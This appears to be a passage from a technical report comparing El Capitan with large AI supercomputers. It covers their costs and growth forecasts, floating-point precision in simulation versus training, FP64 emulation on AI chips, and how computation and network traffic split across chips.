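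The Department of Energy's budget plans leave little room for a faster replacement cycle. Planned spending on computers would grow by about 2% a year, from $265 million in 2028 to $282 million in 2031. By comparison, Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. The NNSA does plan to deploy and test another large machine, Mission, during fiscal 2027. But Colossus 2, a single AI site, had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by June 2026, more than the $33.5 billion the department plans for the entire NNSA in fiscal 2028, including warheads, production plants and naval reactors.

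The owner of an AI site raises the money to build it up front, from its own revenue, investors or lenders, and recovers it by selling computing or the products of its models. Epoch's cost figures give the capital a site needs by the time it opens, though the owner may take many more years to repay its loans. A developer that rents its computing pays a yearly fee instead. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* examined a contract for Google's TPU chips, reportedly worth "tens of billions of dollars" for more than a gigawatt. It suggested that the terms could be about $12 billion a year for five years, or $60 billion in total, for 1.2 GW of total facility power. At Epoch's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, such a site would cost about $36 billion to build, and the remaining $24 billion or so would have to cover electricity, staff, interest and profit.

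A company can therefore expand as fast as lenders and customers allow, without waiting for a yearly budget. SpaceX expanded Colossus 2 from 239 MW in October 2025 to 1,246 MW in late October 2026, adding the equivalent of El Capitan's peak power about every two weeks. But construction could stop quickly if customers stopped paying or lenders lost confidence, while the NNSA would probably still receive its few hundred million dollars a year.

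Frontier AI developers expand mostly by adding new clusters while keeping older ones running. Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, was still running in 2026 alongside its much larger successor. Livermore, by contrast, runs an old flagship alongside a new one for only about 18 months.

### The forecast for 2030

In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to forecast that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW of power and two million chips, with hardware worth $200 billion. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, needed about 300 MW, and its hardware had cost about $7 billion. Power needs had been doubling every 13 months, which over 63 months would raise 300 MW to 8.6 GW. Hardware cost had been growing 1.9-fold a year, which would raise $7 billion to just over $200 billion in the same period.

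So far the sites have kept up with the trend. The trend implies about 870 MW for November 2026, and Colossus 2 already has 1,246 MW. For June 2028 it implies 2.4 GW and $56 billion in hardware. The largest site Epoch expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. If servers and network make up the usual 26/38 of its projected $85.7 billion cost, its hardware will cost about $59 billion.

The forecast is most doubtful in its last two years. Reaching 9 GW by June 2030 would take another fourfold increase from Fairwater's planned size, and no site on Epoch's list of the largest planned data centers comes near 9 GW. The list is weak evidence against the forecast, though, because Epoch includes only projects that have started construction, which in practice limits the list to the next two or three years. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle. They compared 9 GW to the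 output of nine nuclear reactors and wrote that no existing industrial facility operated on such a scale. They suggested spreading a training run over several sites to get around the problem.

Planned data centers can also be scaled back and delayed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling and other overheads. If the older figure also included overheads, as the comparison with a city suggests, the planned power has fallen by about a fifth and the date has moved back by at least a few months.

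The five largest planned sites in Epoch's data (Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2) would have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by the end of 2028. Under the forecast, a single campus would have about that much a year and a half later, roughly the peak draw of 260 El Capitans.

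## Numerical precision

Stargate Abilene has about 23 times El Capitan's capacity in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training. Their capacities are in the same range in the 64-bit arithmetic used for physics simulation, and about 90% of Abilene's 64-bit capacity comes from the oldest quarter of its chips. The newest AI chips have very little 64-bit hardware because AI training, unlike most physics simulation, can use low-precision numbers.

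### How a computer rounds

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. The computer stores a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a significand that holds its digits:

value = ± significand × 2^exponent

The first binary digit of the significand is almost always 1, so the computer stores only the digits after it. More significand bits put neighboring numbers closer together, and more exponent bits widen the range. FP4, with two exponent bits and one significand bit, can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The computer has to round any other result to one of these.

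| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits stored | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest rounding error, as a fraction of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2.2 × 10^-16 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The labels E4M3 and E2M1 give the number of exponent and significand bits. The errors in the last column apply to numbers within each format's normal range. Very small numbers have larger relative errors and may round to zero.

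In BF16, adding 0.001 to 1 has no effect. The exact answer, 1.001, lies between two adjacent BF16 numbers, 1 and 1.0078, and the computer rounds it to the closer one, 1. A program that repeats the addition a thousand times still gets 1 instead of 2. In FP32, the same program would end within about 0.0001 of 2.

### Small changes over many time steps

A physics simulation advances in time steps so short that most cells change only slightly in each one. Every step therefore adds small changes to much larger totals, the same kind of addition that BF16 failed to handle.

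Rounding can even create mass. Suppose one cell in a BF16 simulation holds 1 unit of mass, its neighbor holds 0.1, and 0.001 units flow from the first to the second at each step. The first cell should drop to 0.999, but BF16 numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so the result rounds back to 1. Near 0.1 they are only 0.0005 apart, so the neighbor gains about 0.001. After roughly 280 steps the neighbor reaches 0.5, where the spacing widens to 0.0039 and further additions are rounded away. The first cell still holds 1, so total mass has risen from 1.1 to 1.5 although none has entered the simulation.

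Errors in FP32 would be harder to notice. Each addition can be off by up to 6 × 10^-8 of the total, so a million steps could produce an error of 6% if every error went the same way, or about 0.006% if the errors were random. In FP64, the worst case after a million steps is about one part in ten billion. Some calculations also magnify rounding errors, and the condition number measures how much. Solving a set of equations with a condition number of 10^10 can lose about ten decimal digits of accuracy, which would leave six of FP64's sixteen digits and none of FP32's seven.

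Energy errors work the same way, and they are hard to recognize because they resemble real physical effects. A cell with slightly too much energy is slightly too hot, which changes its pressure and then the motion of the material around it. Since 1992, Livermore's designers have had no new nuclear tests that would expose such an error.

Some sums in a simulation don't need FP64. A program can add in FP32 and use a second variable to track the rounding error from each addition, a technique called Kahan summation. Such methods take extra operations and careful programming, whereas FP64 gives a large margin of precision everywhere.

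### Why training tolerates coarse numbers

Training also makes small changes to stored numbers over many steps. If a model's weights (its adjustable parameters) existed only in BF16, a weight of 1 would stay at 1 despite repeated updates of 0.001, because each result would round back to 1. Developers avoid this by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. At each step, the software rounds a copy of the weights to a smaller format and uses it for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. The chip multiplies the rounded numbers but adds the products in higher precision. The training method in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also keeps the weight gradients and the optimizer's running averages in FP32.

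The gradient is an estimate of how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. It would be noisy even with exact arithmetic, because the software computes it from a small sample of text and another sample would give a different result. Random rounding errors add somewhat to this noise. If one training step moves a weight too far, later gradients tend to push it back. A simulation has no such correction, because each step starts from the device state computed in the previous step, including any error.

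Rounding errors do more harm when they are biased in one direction. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary rounding turns many small gradients into zero, which slows learning. The usual remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on the distance to each neighboring value. In BF16, for example, 1.001 becomes 1.0078 about 13% of the time and 1 otherwise, so the results average to 1.001.

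FP4 also has a narrow range, with a largest value of 6, so the software divides numbers into short blocks and gives each block a shared scale factor. The industry-standard MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 numbers with a power of two as the scale. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. If one number in a block is a hundred times larger than the rest, scaling it down to 6 makes the others round to zero. NVIDIA and Wang et al. therefore apply a Hadamard transform in parts of the calculation, which spreads a large value over its neighbors and cancels out in the final product.

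These measures still don't allow FP4 everywhere. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in FP4, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. It stayed stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. "FP4 training" therefore means most multiplications use FP4, while the most sensitive parts of the model stay in larger formats.

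### Results of FP8 and FP4 pretraining

Researchers usually compare formats by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. FP8 has little effect on loss. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result. The test models had 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens with less than a 0.50% difference in perplexity, which rises exponentially with loss. This corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.005.

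*Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small open model, estimates that the accuracy lost to FP8 was worth about 2% of the training computation. FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast at 1.7 billion parameters, so the trade was clearly worthwhile. FP8 doesn't always work, though. *Apertus* (2025) reports that developers switched an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Speed rose by 26%, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss climbed and they went back to the earlier format. They later made FP8 training more stable by rearranging parts of the model.

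FP4 results vary more. In a 2025 test, NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with FP8 on a 12-billion-parameter model. The NVFP4 version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version, but it was about three points lower on coding. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the company's later use of NVFP4 for a far larger model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several FP4 methods on the same model and finds that the gap with higher-precision training is three times as large for the worst method as for the best.

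| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just above 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
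| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.2% |

All but the first row compare FP4 with BF16. The figure for the largest model is indirect, because NVIDIA did not train a second 550-billion-parameter model from the start. Instead, it took saved copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the loss with that of the main run. The main run became unstable at one point, and switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that FP4 rounding was not sustaining the instability.

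Short tests of FP4 training can be misleading. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their FP4 methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so the 0.2% gap Wang and colleagues reported after only 2.1 billion is weak evidence about long runs. A small gap can also require more extra training than its size suggests, since their FP4 model needed 5% more steps than the BF16 one to reach the same target. NVIDIA and AMD published most of this work, and both market their chips on low-precision speed. DeepSeek has been more cautious. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes introducing FP4 after pretraining, within a framework built for FP8.

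FP8 pretraining is now routine, and FP4 pretraining has worked at 550 billion parameters. This shift to lower precision widens the gap between El Capitan and newer AI machines. El Capitan's MI300As can run FP8 but have no FP4 units. Wang and colleagues, who used the closely related MI300X, had to simulate FP4 on slower hardware. In FP8, a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an MI300A. By NVIDIA's figures, a B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which makes it more than seven times as fast as an MI300A running FP8.

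### El Capitan's three benchmark scores

El Capitan's highest score on three tests is almost a thousand times its lowest. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 1.809 exaflop/s on High-Performance Linpack (HPL) and 17.41 petaflop/s (0.01741 exaflop/s) on HPCG.

HPL uses FP64 arithmetic to solve a dense set of linear equations, meaning that every unknown appears in every equation. The program eliminates unknowns in large groups, which turns most of the work into multiplying big matrices. A chip can then use each number it fetches from memory many times, so its arithmetic units stay busy.

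HPCG, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, also solves linear equations in FP64, but they describe a three-dimensional grid in which each point depends only on its neighbors. Most entries in the matrix are zero, and the program skips them. It starts from a guess and improves it step by step, reading the whole matrix each time. Each nonzero entry takes up about 12 bytes (8 for the value and 4 for its position), and the chip uses it for just one multiplication and one addition. AMD rates the MI300A's memory at 5.3 terabytes per second, so the most that memory speed allows is:

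5.3 terabytes per second ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations ≈ 0.9 teraflop/s per chip

Memory speed limits all 44,544 chips together to about 39 petaflop/s, however fast their arithmetic units are. The measured score is less than half of that because the chips also have to read other data and wait for one another. The measured score is about 1% of the HPL score. Programs that work on grids, such as weapons simulations, are likely to depend on memory speed to some extent too.

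HPL-MxP solves dense equations like those in HPL and must reach FP64 accuracy, but it may do most of the work in lower precision. The program first finds a rough solution with low-precision arithmetic. It then measures the remaining error in FP64, solves for a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer is accurate enough. The organizers chose equations that suit this method. El Capitan's score is 9.2 times its HPL result and about 38% of its 16-bit peak of 43.7 exaflop/s. HPL-MxP is the closest of the three tests to AI training, though it still measures how fast a machine solves equations.

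SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from NVIDIA B200s, reaches only 7% of El Capitan's score on HPL, but 20% on HPL-MxP and 22% on HPCG. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists its HPCG score as 3.76 petaflop/s. AI chips also need fast memory, so they can do well on physics problems that depend on memory speed, provided they have enough FP64 hardware to keep up with that memory.

### FP64 speed from V100 to Rubin

Many recent chips have both general-purpose FP64 vector units and faster FP64 matrix units that only multiply matrices. The table gives peak speeds in teraflop/s from the vendors' specifications, excluding sparse speeds. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) collects the published figures for Blackwell Ultra (the B300) and Rubin. NVIDIA has marked Rubin's figures as preliminary.

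| Chip | FP64, vector | FP64, matrix | 16-bit | FP8 | 16-bit speed ÷ FP64 vector speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Sierra) | 7.8 | – | 125 | – | 16 |
| MI300A (El Capitan) | 61 | 123 | 981 | 1,961 | 16 |
| H100 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 29 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 40 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 56 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | about 1,900 |
| Rubin | 33 | – | 4,000 | 17,500 | about 120 |

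The B300 is about 97% slower than the B200 in FP64 because NVIDIA gave more of the chip's limited space to the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers pay for. Rubin returns to roughly the H100's FP64 level. AMD has made a similar cut in FP64 speed. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports 5 teraflop/s of FP64 for AMD's MI455X, compared with 78.6 in matrix arithmetic for the earlier MI355X.

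AI clusters of the H100 generation could match El Capitan in FP64 through their size. *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts 100,000 H100s at about 6 exaflop/s and El Capitan at 2.7, but this compares the H100's matrix units with the MI300A's vector units. Comparing the same type of unit, the H100s lead by about a quarter, with 3.4 exaflop/s to 2.7 on vector units and 6.7 to 5.5 on matrix units. These are peak figures, and the article notes that a real HPL run also needs an excellent network and hours of operation without a crash.

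A much larger cluster of B300s would fall short:

500,000 × 1.3 teraflop/s = 0.65 exaflop/s

That is about a quarter of El Capitan's vector peak, which would take about 2.1 million B300s to equal. Abilene's 302,400 B300s provide about 0.4 exaflop/s of FP64, and its roughly 100,800 B200s provide about 4.0 exaflop/s. The total of 4.4 exaflop/s is more than El Capitan's vector peak but less than its matrix peak. If Oracle replaced the B200s with B300s, the site would gain AI capacity but lose nearly 90% of its FP64 capacity.

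The chips' number format doesn't affect how an air gap works, so it doesn't make an AI cluster harder to isolate. But weapons computers and AI clusters may come to share fewer parts, and Livermore's experience of testing, repairing and updating its machines in isolation would then apply less directly to AI sites.

### Emulating FP64 on AI chips

Software can recover some of the missing FP64 speed by replacing each high-precision multiplication with many low-precision ones. The main method is the Ozaki scheme for matrix multiplication, which has two versions.

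The first version works like long multiplication. Hardware that handles only two-digit numbers can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It multiplies each part of the first number by each part of the second, shifts the four products into place and adds them to get 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It splits each matrix into slices of small whole numbers, multiplies the slices exactly on low-precision units, and adds the results with the right scaling. Reaching FP64 accuracy with 8-bit integers (INT8) takes seven or eight slices per matrix, and therefore up to 64 multiplications, although the program can skip those that contribute very little.

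The second version uses remainders. To find 23 × 17, it divides both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and multiplies only the remainders. The product must then leave remainders of 6, 6 and 1, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that only one number below 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) does so, which is 391. Reaching FP64 accuracy with INT8 takes 15 or 16 divisors, and each adds a fixed amount of work, so this version usually needs fewer multiplications than slicing. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) extends both versions to FP4 units by writing integers in base 13.

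Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, estimates how fast the remainder method could be on a B300. He assumes that one FP64 matrix multiplication takes 37 FP8 multiplications, so the limit is 5,000 ÷ 37, or about 135 teraflop/s, roughly a hundred times the chip's native FP64 speed. For Rubin, the same calculation gives 473 teraflop/s, while NVIDIA advertises about 200. Much of the difference may come from the time spent converting FP64 numbers into remainders. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce that time.

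The measured speed of emulation depends heavily on matrix size. Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work at AMD, tested the remainder method on an AMD MI355X and on NVIDIA's B200 and GB300 (a system with B300-generation GPUs). On the MI355X and B200, INT8 emulation beat native FP64 only for matrices of at least 4,096 rows and columns. On the GB300, INT8 emulation never reached the B200's native FP64 speed, and FP8 emulation reached it only for matrices of at least 8,192 rows and columns. Emulation also raised the memory needed for matrices of 40,960 rows and columns from 37.5 gigabytes to between 100 and 120, and the test on the B200 ran out of memory.

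In the first tests, which multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17, emulation agreed closely with native FP64 as long as it used enough slices or divisors. A harder test multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the emulated result became less accurate as the range of powers grew, and eventually it was badly wrong. This happens because all the numbers in a row share one scale, so the small ones lose digits when the row also contains very large ones.

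Software can guard against this. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) presents a method that estimates the range of the inputs and then chooses enough slices to reach FP64-level accuracy. The check adds less than 10% to the running time, not counting the time for any extra slices. NVIDIA has built the method into its standard mathematics library, according to Hayashi and colleagues.

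The most serious objection is that much of scientific computing is not matrix multiplication. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that large, dense matrix multiplication dominates less than 10% of scientific workloads. Other programs on a B300 depend mostly on the chip's 1.3 teraflop/s of native FP64. Matsuoka gives the example of a common grid calculation that the B300's memory could support at 4 teraflop/s, but its FP64 units limit it to 1.3. Of 131 program kernels that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured on AMD's MI350-series chips, about 50 would also run into the FP64 limit on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

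Matsuoka replies that programmers can reorganize many of these other calculations as FP8 matrix operations, and that emulation would then run as fast as memory allows. This conclusion comes from a performance model and has not yet been fully tested by measurement. Matsuoka concedes exceptions. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the central operation in HPCG, still runs better on native FP64 units with present software. Emulated three-dimensional Fourier transforms would take five to seven times as long as memory speed alone requires, though they would still run faster than on the B300's native FP64 units.

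500,000 B300s could in principle reach 67 exaflop/s on dense matrix multiplication by emulation, about twelve times El Capitan's matrix peak. Emulation would speed up only the part of a weapons code that does such multiplication. If that part took up 10% of the running time, even infinitely fast emulation would shorten the run by no more than 10%.

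## Computation and network traffic in a physics simulation and a pretraining run

A physics simulation and a pretraining run both repeat one step many thousands of times and split each step over thousands of chips. In the simulation, a chip mostly exchanges data with the few chips that hold neighboring regions of space. In pretraining, chips that work on different text combine their results at every step, and chips that share one copy of the model exchange even more data. Relative to the speed of its chips, El Capitan's network between nodes is about as fast as the networks between racks at AI sites. The main difference is inside the rack, where newer AI machines join 72 chips with very fast links and El Capitan joins only four.

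### One time step of a simulation

The weapons codes are mostly closed to outsiders, but the laboratories have published the methods behind several of them, along with small stand-in programs. The software gives each chip a block of neighboring cells, each with a density, a temperature and other values that change over time. One test problem for Livermore's Ares code had 103 million cells and ran for 25,000 steps, according to *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022).

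A step usually starts with the motion of the material. Slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory give the order of calculations in LULESH, a simplified Livermore program for testing hardware. The program calculates the forces on each part of the mesh from pressure and stress, then the acceleration, velocity and new position. This movement changes the volume of the cells, so the program then updates their energy, pressure and speed of sound.

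LULESH's mesh moves with the material, so its cells can stretch and tangle. Livermore's MARBL code lets the mesh move until it is too distorted, then relaxes it into a better shape and transfers the solution onto the new mesh (*Matrix-free approaches for GPU acceleration of a high-order finite element hydrodynamics application*, 2021). Los Alamos's RAGE code instead keeps the mesh in place and lets material flow through it. At every step, it splits cells where quantities change sharply, such as at the boundary between two materials, and merges cells where less detail is needed.

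The next part of the step is radiation, which carries much of the energy in very hot material. *The RAGE radiation-hydrodynamic code* (2008) treats it as diffusing from cell to cell, much as heat spreads through metal. Radiation moves so quickly that updating each cell from its neighbors' old values would work only with extremely short steps. Codes therefore usually solve for the new values of all cells together, in repeated rounds like those of the HPCG test. Each round needs fresh values from neighboring chips, so a time step can include dozens of exchanges. The fluid calculation can also need such a solve. *Laghos*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's description of a benchmark program, lists a solve over the whole mesh as one of the three main computations in each step.

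Other codes use a Monte Carlo method, which follows randomly sampled packets of radiation through the mesh. NNSA says this is often the most computationally demanding part of complex simulations of fusion and other very hot, dense matter. The packets crowd into some regions, so a few chips have most of the work while the rest wait. A Los Alamos team made some problems run up to four times as fast by redividing the mesh among the chips whenever the load became too uneven.

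Before the next step can begin, the chips have to agree on how long it will be. The usual limit is the Courant condition, which keeps a wave from crossing a whole cell in one step:

time step ≤ C × cell width ÷ (material speed + sound speed)

C is a safety factor, typically below one. In a cell 0.1 millimeters wide, with the material at rest and a sound speed of 5 kilometers per second, a sound wave crosses in 20 nanoseconds. Each chip finds the shortest limit among its own cells, and the network then finds the minimum over all chips. Each chip sends only one number, but every chip has to wait for the result. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the condition then requires twice as many steps, for sixteen times the work.

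### How much data neighbors exchange

A cell at the edge of a chip's block has neighbors on another chip. The chips therefore send each other copies of their outermost cells, a process called halo exchange. If a block is a cube with n cells along each side, it contains n³ cells and has six faces of n² cells each:

share of cells sent = 6n² ÷ n³ = 6 ÷ n

A block 10 cells wide sends 60% of its cells, one 100 cells wide sends 6%, and one 1,000 cells wide sends 0.6%. These figures are slightly too high because edge cells count more than once. Larger blocks need more computing per byte sent, so a simulation that fills each chip's memory puts little load on the network.

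*Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of rocket exhaust on El Capitan that used blocks 1,380 cells wide. The method reads up to three cells past each boundary, so the boundary cells that chips exchange equal 1.3% of a block. Each cell has five values, stored in 16 bits each, so one exchange comes to about 0.34 gigabytes (GB) per chip. Each time step has three stages with one exchange per stage, for a total of about 1 GB per chip, which El Capitan's network can send in roughly 0.04 seconds.

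The computing took far longer. At the measured 17.4 nanoseconds per cell, a block of 2.6 billion cells needs about 46 seconds per step. The true traffic is higher than estimated because the method exchanges an extra pressure term, but even ten times the estimated traffic would take less than 1% of the step.

Researchers test the effect of communication in two ways. In weak scaling, the problem grows with the number of chips, so each chip's block stays the same size. In strong scaling, the problem stays the same size, so the blocks shrink as chips are added. An efficiency of 100% means that no time is lost by adding chips. On El Capitan, Wilfong and colleagues measured 97% for weak scaling but 44% when they spread a problem sized for 32 chips over almost the whole machine. If the blocks started at 1,380 cells wide, they ended at about 125, and the share of its cells that each chip had to send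 grew elevenfold. The run was still about 500 times as fast as on 32 chips.

### Open-science runs on El Capitan

The rocket run was one of several that outside researchers made on El Capitan before it moved to classified work. These runs are the best public evidence of how the machine behaves at full size, although none used a weapons code.

| Run | Accelerators | Problem size | Weak-scaling efficiency |
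|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami | 43,520 | 55.5 trillion unknowns | 92% |
| Rocket exhaust | 43,000 | 113 trillion cells | 97% |
| Space plasma | 32,768 | up to 33 trillion particles | 79% |

In *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025) simulated how pressure and gravity waves travel through the ocean after the seafloor moves. Their tsunami work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in high-performance computing. Their largest problem filled 86% of El Capitan's memory. They ran all of it in double precision because single precision made this type of calculation unstable.

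They also spread a smaller problem, with 434 billion unknowns, from 340 chips to 43,520. The number of mesh elements per chip fell from about 5 million to 39,000. If each chip's block was a cube, its width would have fallen from 171 elements to 34, and the share of elements at the boundary would have risen from 3.5% to 18%. Efficiency was still 79%. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026), El Capitan could run 100,000 steps of this problem in under five minutes, or less than 3 milliseconds per step. The two efficiencies imply that a step of the largest problem would have taken about a third of a second.

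El Capitan was used to show that the method could scale to larger regions. The calculations behind the actual forecast ran on Perlmutter, a Department of Energy machine in Berkeley, and took 538 hours on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs. After those calculations were finished, the system could turn sensor readings into a forecast in 0.2 seconds.

The plasma simulation has a different communication pattern because its particles move between blocks. Markidis, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exascale Implicit Kinetic Plasma Simulations on El Capitan*, modeled the charged particles around a planet. In each step, the program moves the particles, sends those that have left a block to a neighboring chip, adds up the charge and current in each cell, and solves for the electric and magnetic fields. The field solver exchanges boundary cells in every iteration, and when blocks are small, this communication takes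 most of the solver's time. At the largest scale, strong-scaling efficiency fell to 39% for one test problem and 59% for another. Markidis and colleagues attribute the lower weak-scaling figure to interference from other jobs on the machine.

Arithmetic speed was rarely the limit in these programs. Markidis and colleagues projected a sustained 22.4 petaflop/s for their whole program, about 1% of the chips' vector peak. The best of the main tsunami routines reached 6.5%. Pilz and colleagues assumed 40% for AI training, though that is a percentage of a 16-bit peak.

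Full-machine runs of this kind were short. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes tests on 10,752 nodes within a single six-hour session. Most of the effort on the rocket simulation went into debugging problems that appeared only at full scale, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025). The laboratory supported the run mainly as a stress test before El Capitan entered classified service. Its article reports that the run used all 11,136 nodes, while the paper by Wilfong and colleagues reports 10,750.

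### One pretraining step

A pretraining step begins when the cluster reads a batch of text passages, which often totals several million tokens. At about four characters per token, 4 million tokens are only about 16 megabytes for the whole cluster.

In the forward pass, the model processes the text layer by layer and predicts each next token, and the software calculates the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to find the gradient, which has one number for every weight. The software uses the gradient to update the weights. The two passes take about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

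The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip has a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Each chip then has a different gradient, and the chips must add their gradients together, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that all copies make the same update.

In a common version, the chips form a ring. With four chips, each divides its gradient into four parts. In three rounds of passing parts to the next chip and adding, each chip ends up with the full sum for one part. Three more rounds pass the finished parts around until every chip has all four. Each chip has then sent six parts, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. For N chips:

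data each chip sends = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × gradient size

The amount of data each chip sends approaches but never exceeds twice the gradient size as N grows, so adding chips hardly changes it. But if the batch size is fixed, adding chips gives each one less computing to do, and communication takes up more of the step. Halo exchange also takes more time relative to computation as blocks shrink, though each chip sends less data.

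### Splitting a model over many chips

Data parallelism alone does not work for large models. One example is a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token inside each layer, roughly the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Training it takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise master copy and two running averages. The total is 1.1 terabytes, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory.

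The network would also be too slow. With 4,096 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a batch of 4 million tokens takes about one second to compute. The gradient is 140 GB in BF16, so each chip would have to send about 280 GB. At 50 GB per second, a typical speed between servers, that would take 5.6 seconds.

Developers therefore split each copy of the model as well as the batch. In tensor parallelism, several chips share every layer, each multiplying by its own part of the weight matrices. They must add up their partial results before the model can continue, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds consecutive layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers.

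Suppose the 4,096 chips form 64 copies of the model, with 64 chips per copy. Each copy has eight pipeline stages of ten layers each, and eight chips share the layers in each stage. Each chip then holds about 1.1 billion of the weights. The table gives estimates of what each chip sends in a one-second step.

| Traffic | Data sent per chip | Time at 50 GB per second | Time at 450 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
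| Gradients, between copies | 4.3 GB | 0.09 s | 0.01 s |
| Partial results, within a layer | 72 GB | 1.4 s | 0.16 s |
| Results passed between stages | 0.26 GB | 0.005 s | under 0.001 s |

Tensor parallelism produces about 94% of the traffic. Sending this traffic over a network at 50 GB per second would take longer than the computation itself, so developers usually keep each tensor-parallel group within one set of fast links, such as those inside an H100 server, which run at 450 GB per second. The chips can send gradients while the backward pass is still running, so most of the time spent sending them overlaps with computation.

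Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but chips in the later stages are idle at the beginning of a step and chips in the earlier stages are idle at the end. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces reduces this idle time. With p stages and m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1), or 18% for eight stages and 32 pieces.

Many recent models also use expert parallelism. Some layers in these models consist of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so the software sends each token's data to the right chips and brings the results back. Any chip in the group may need to send data to any other, and the amounts change with the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight for each token. Its developers limited each token to four servers to reduce traffic,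 according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

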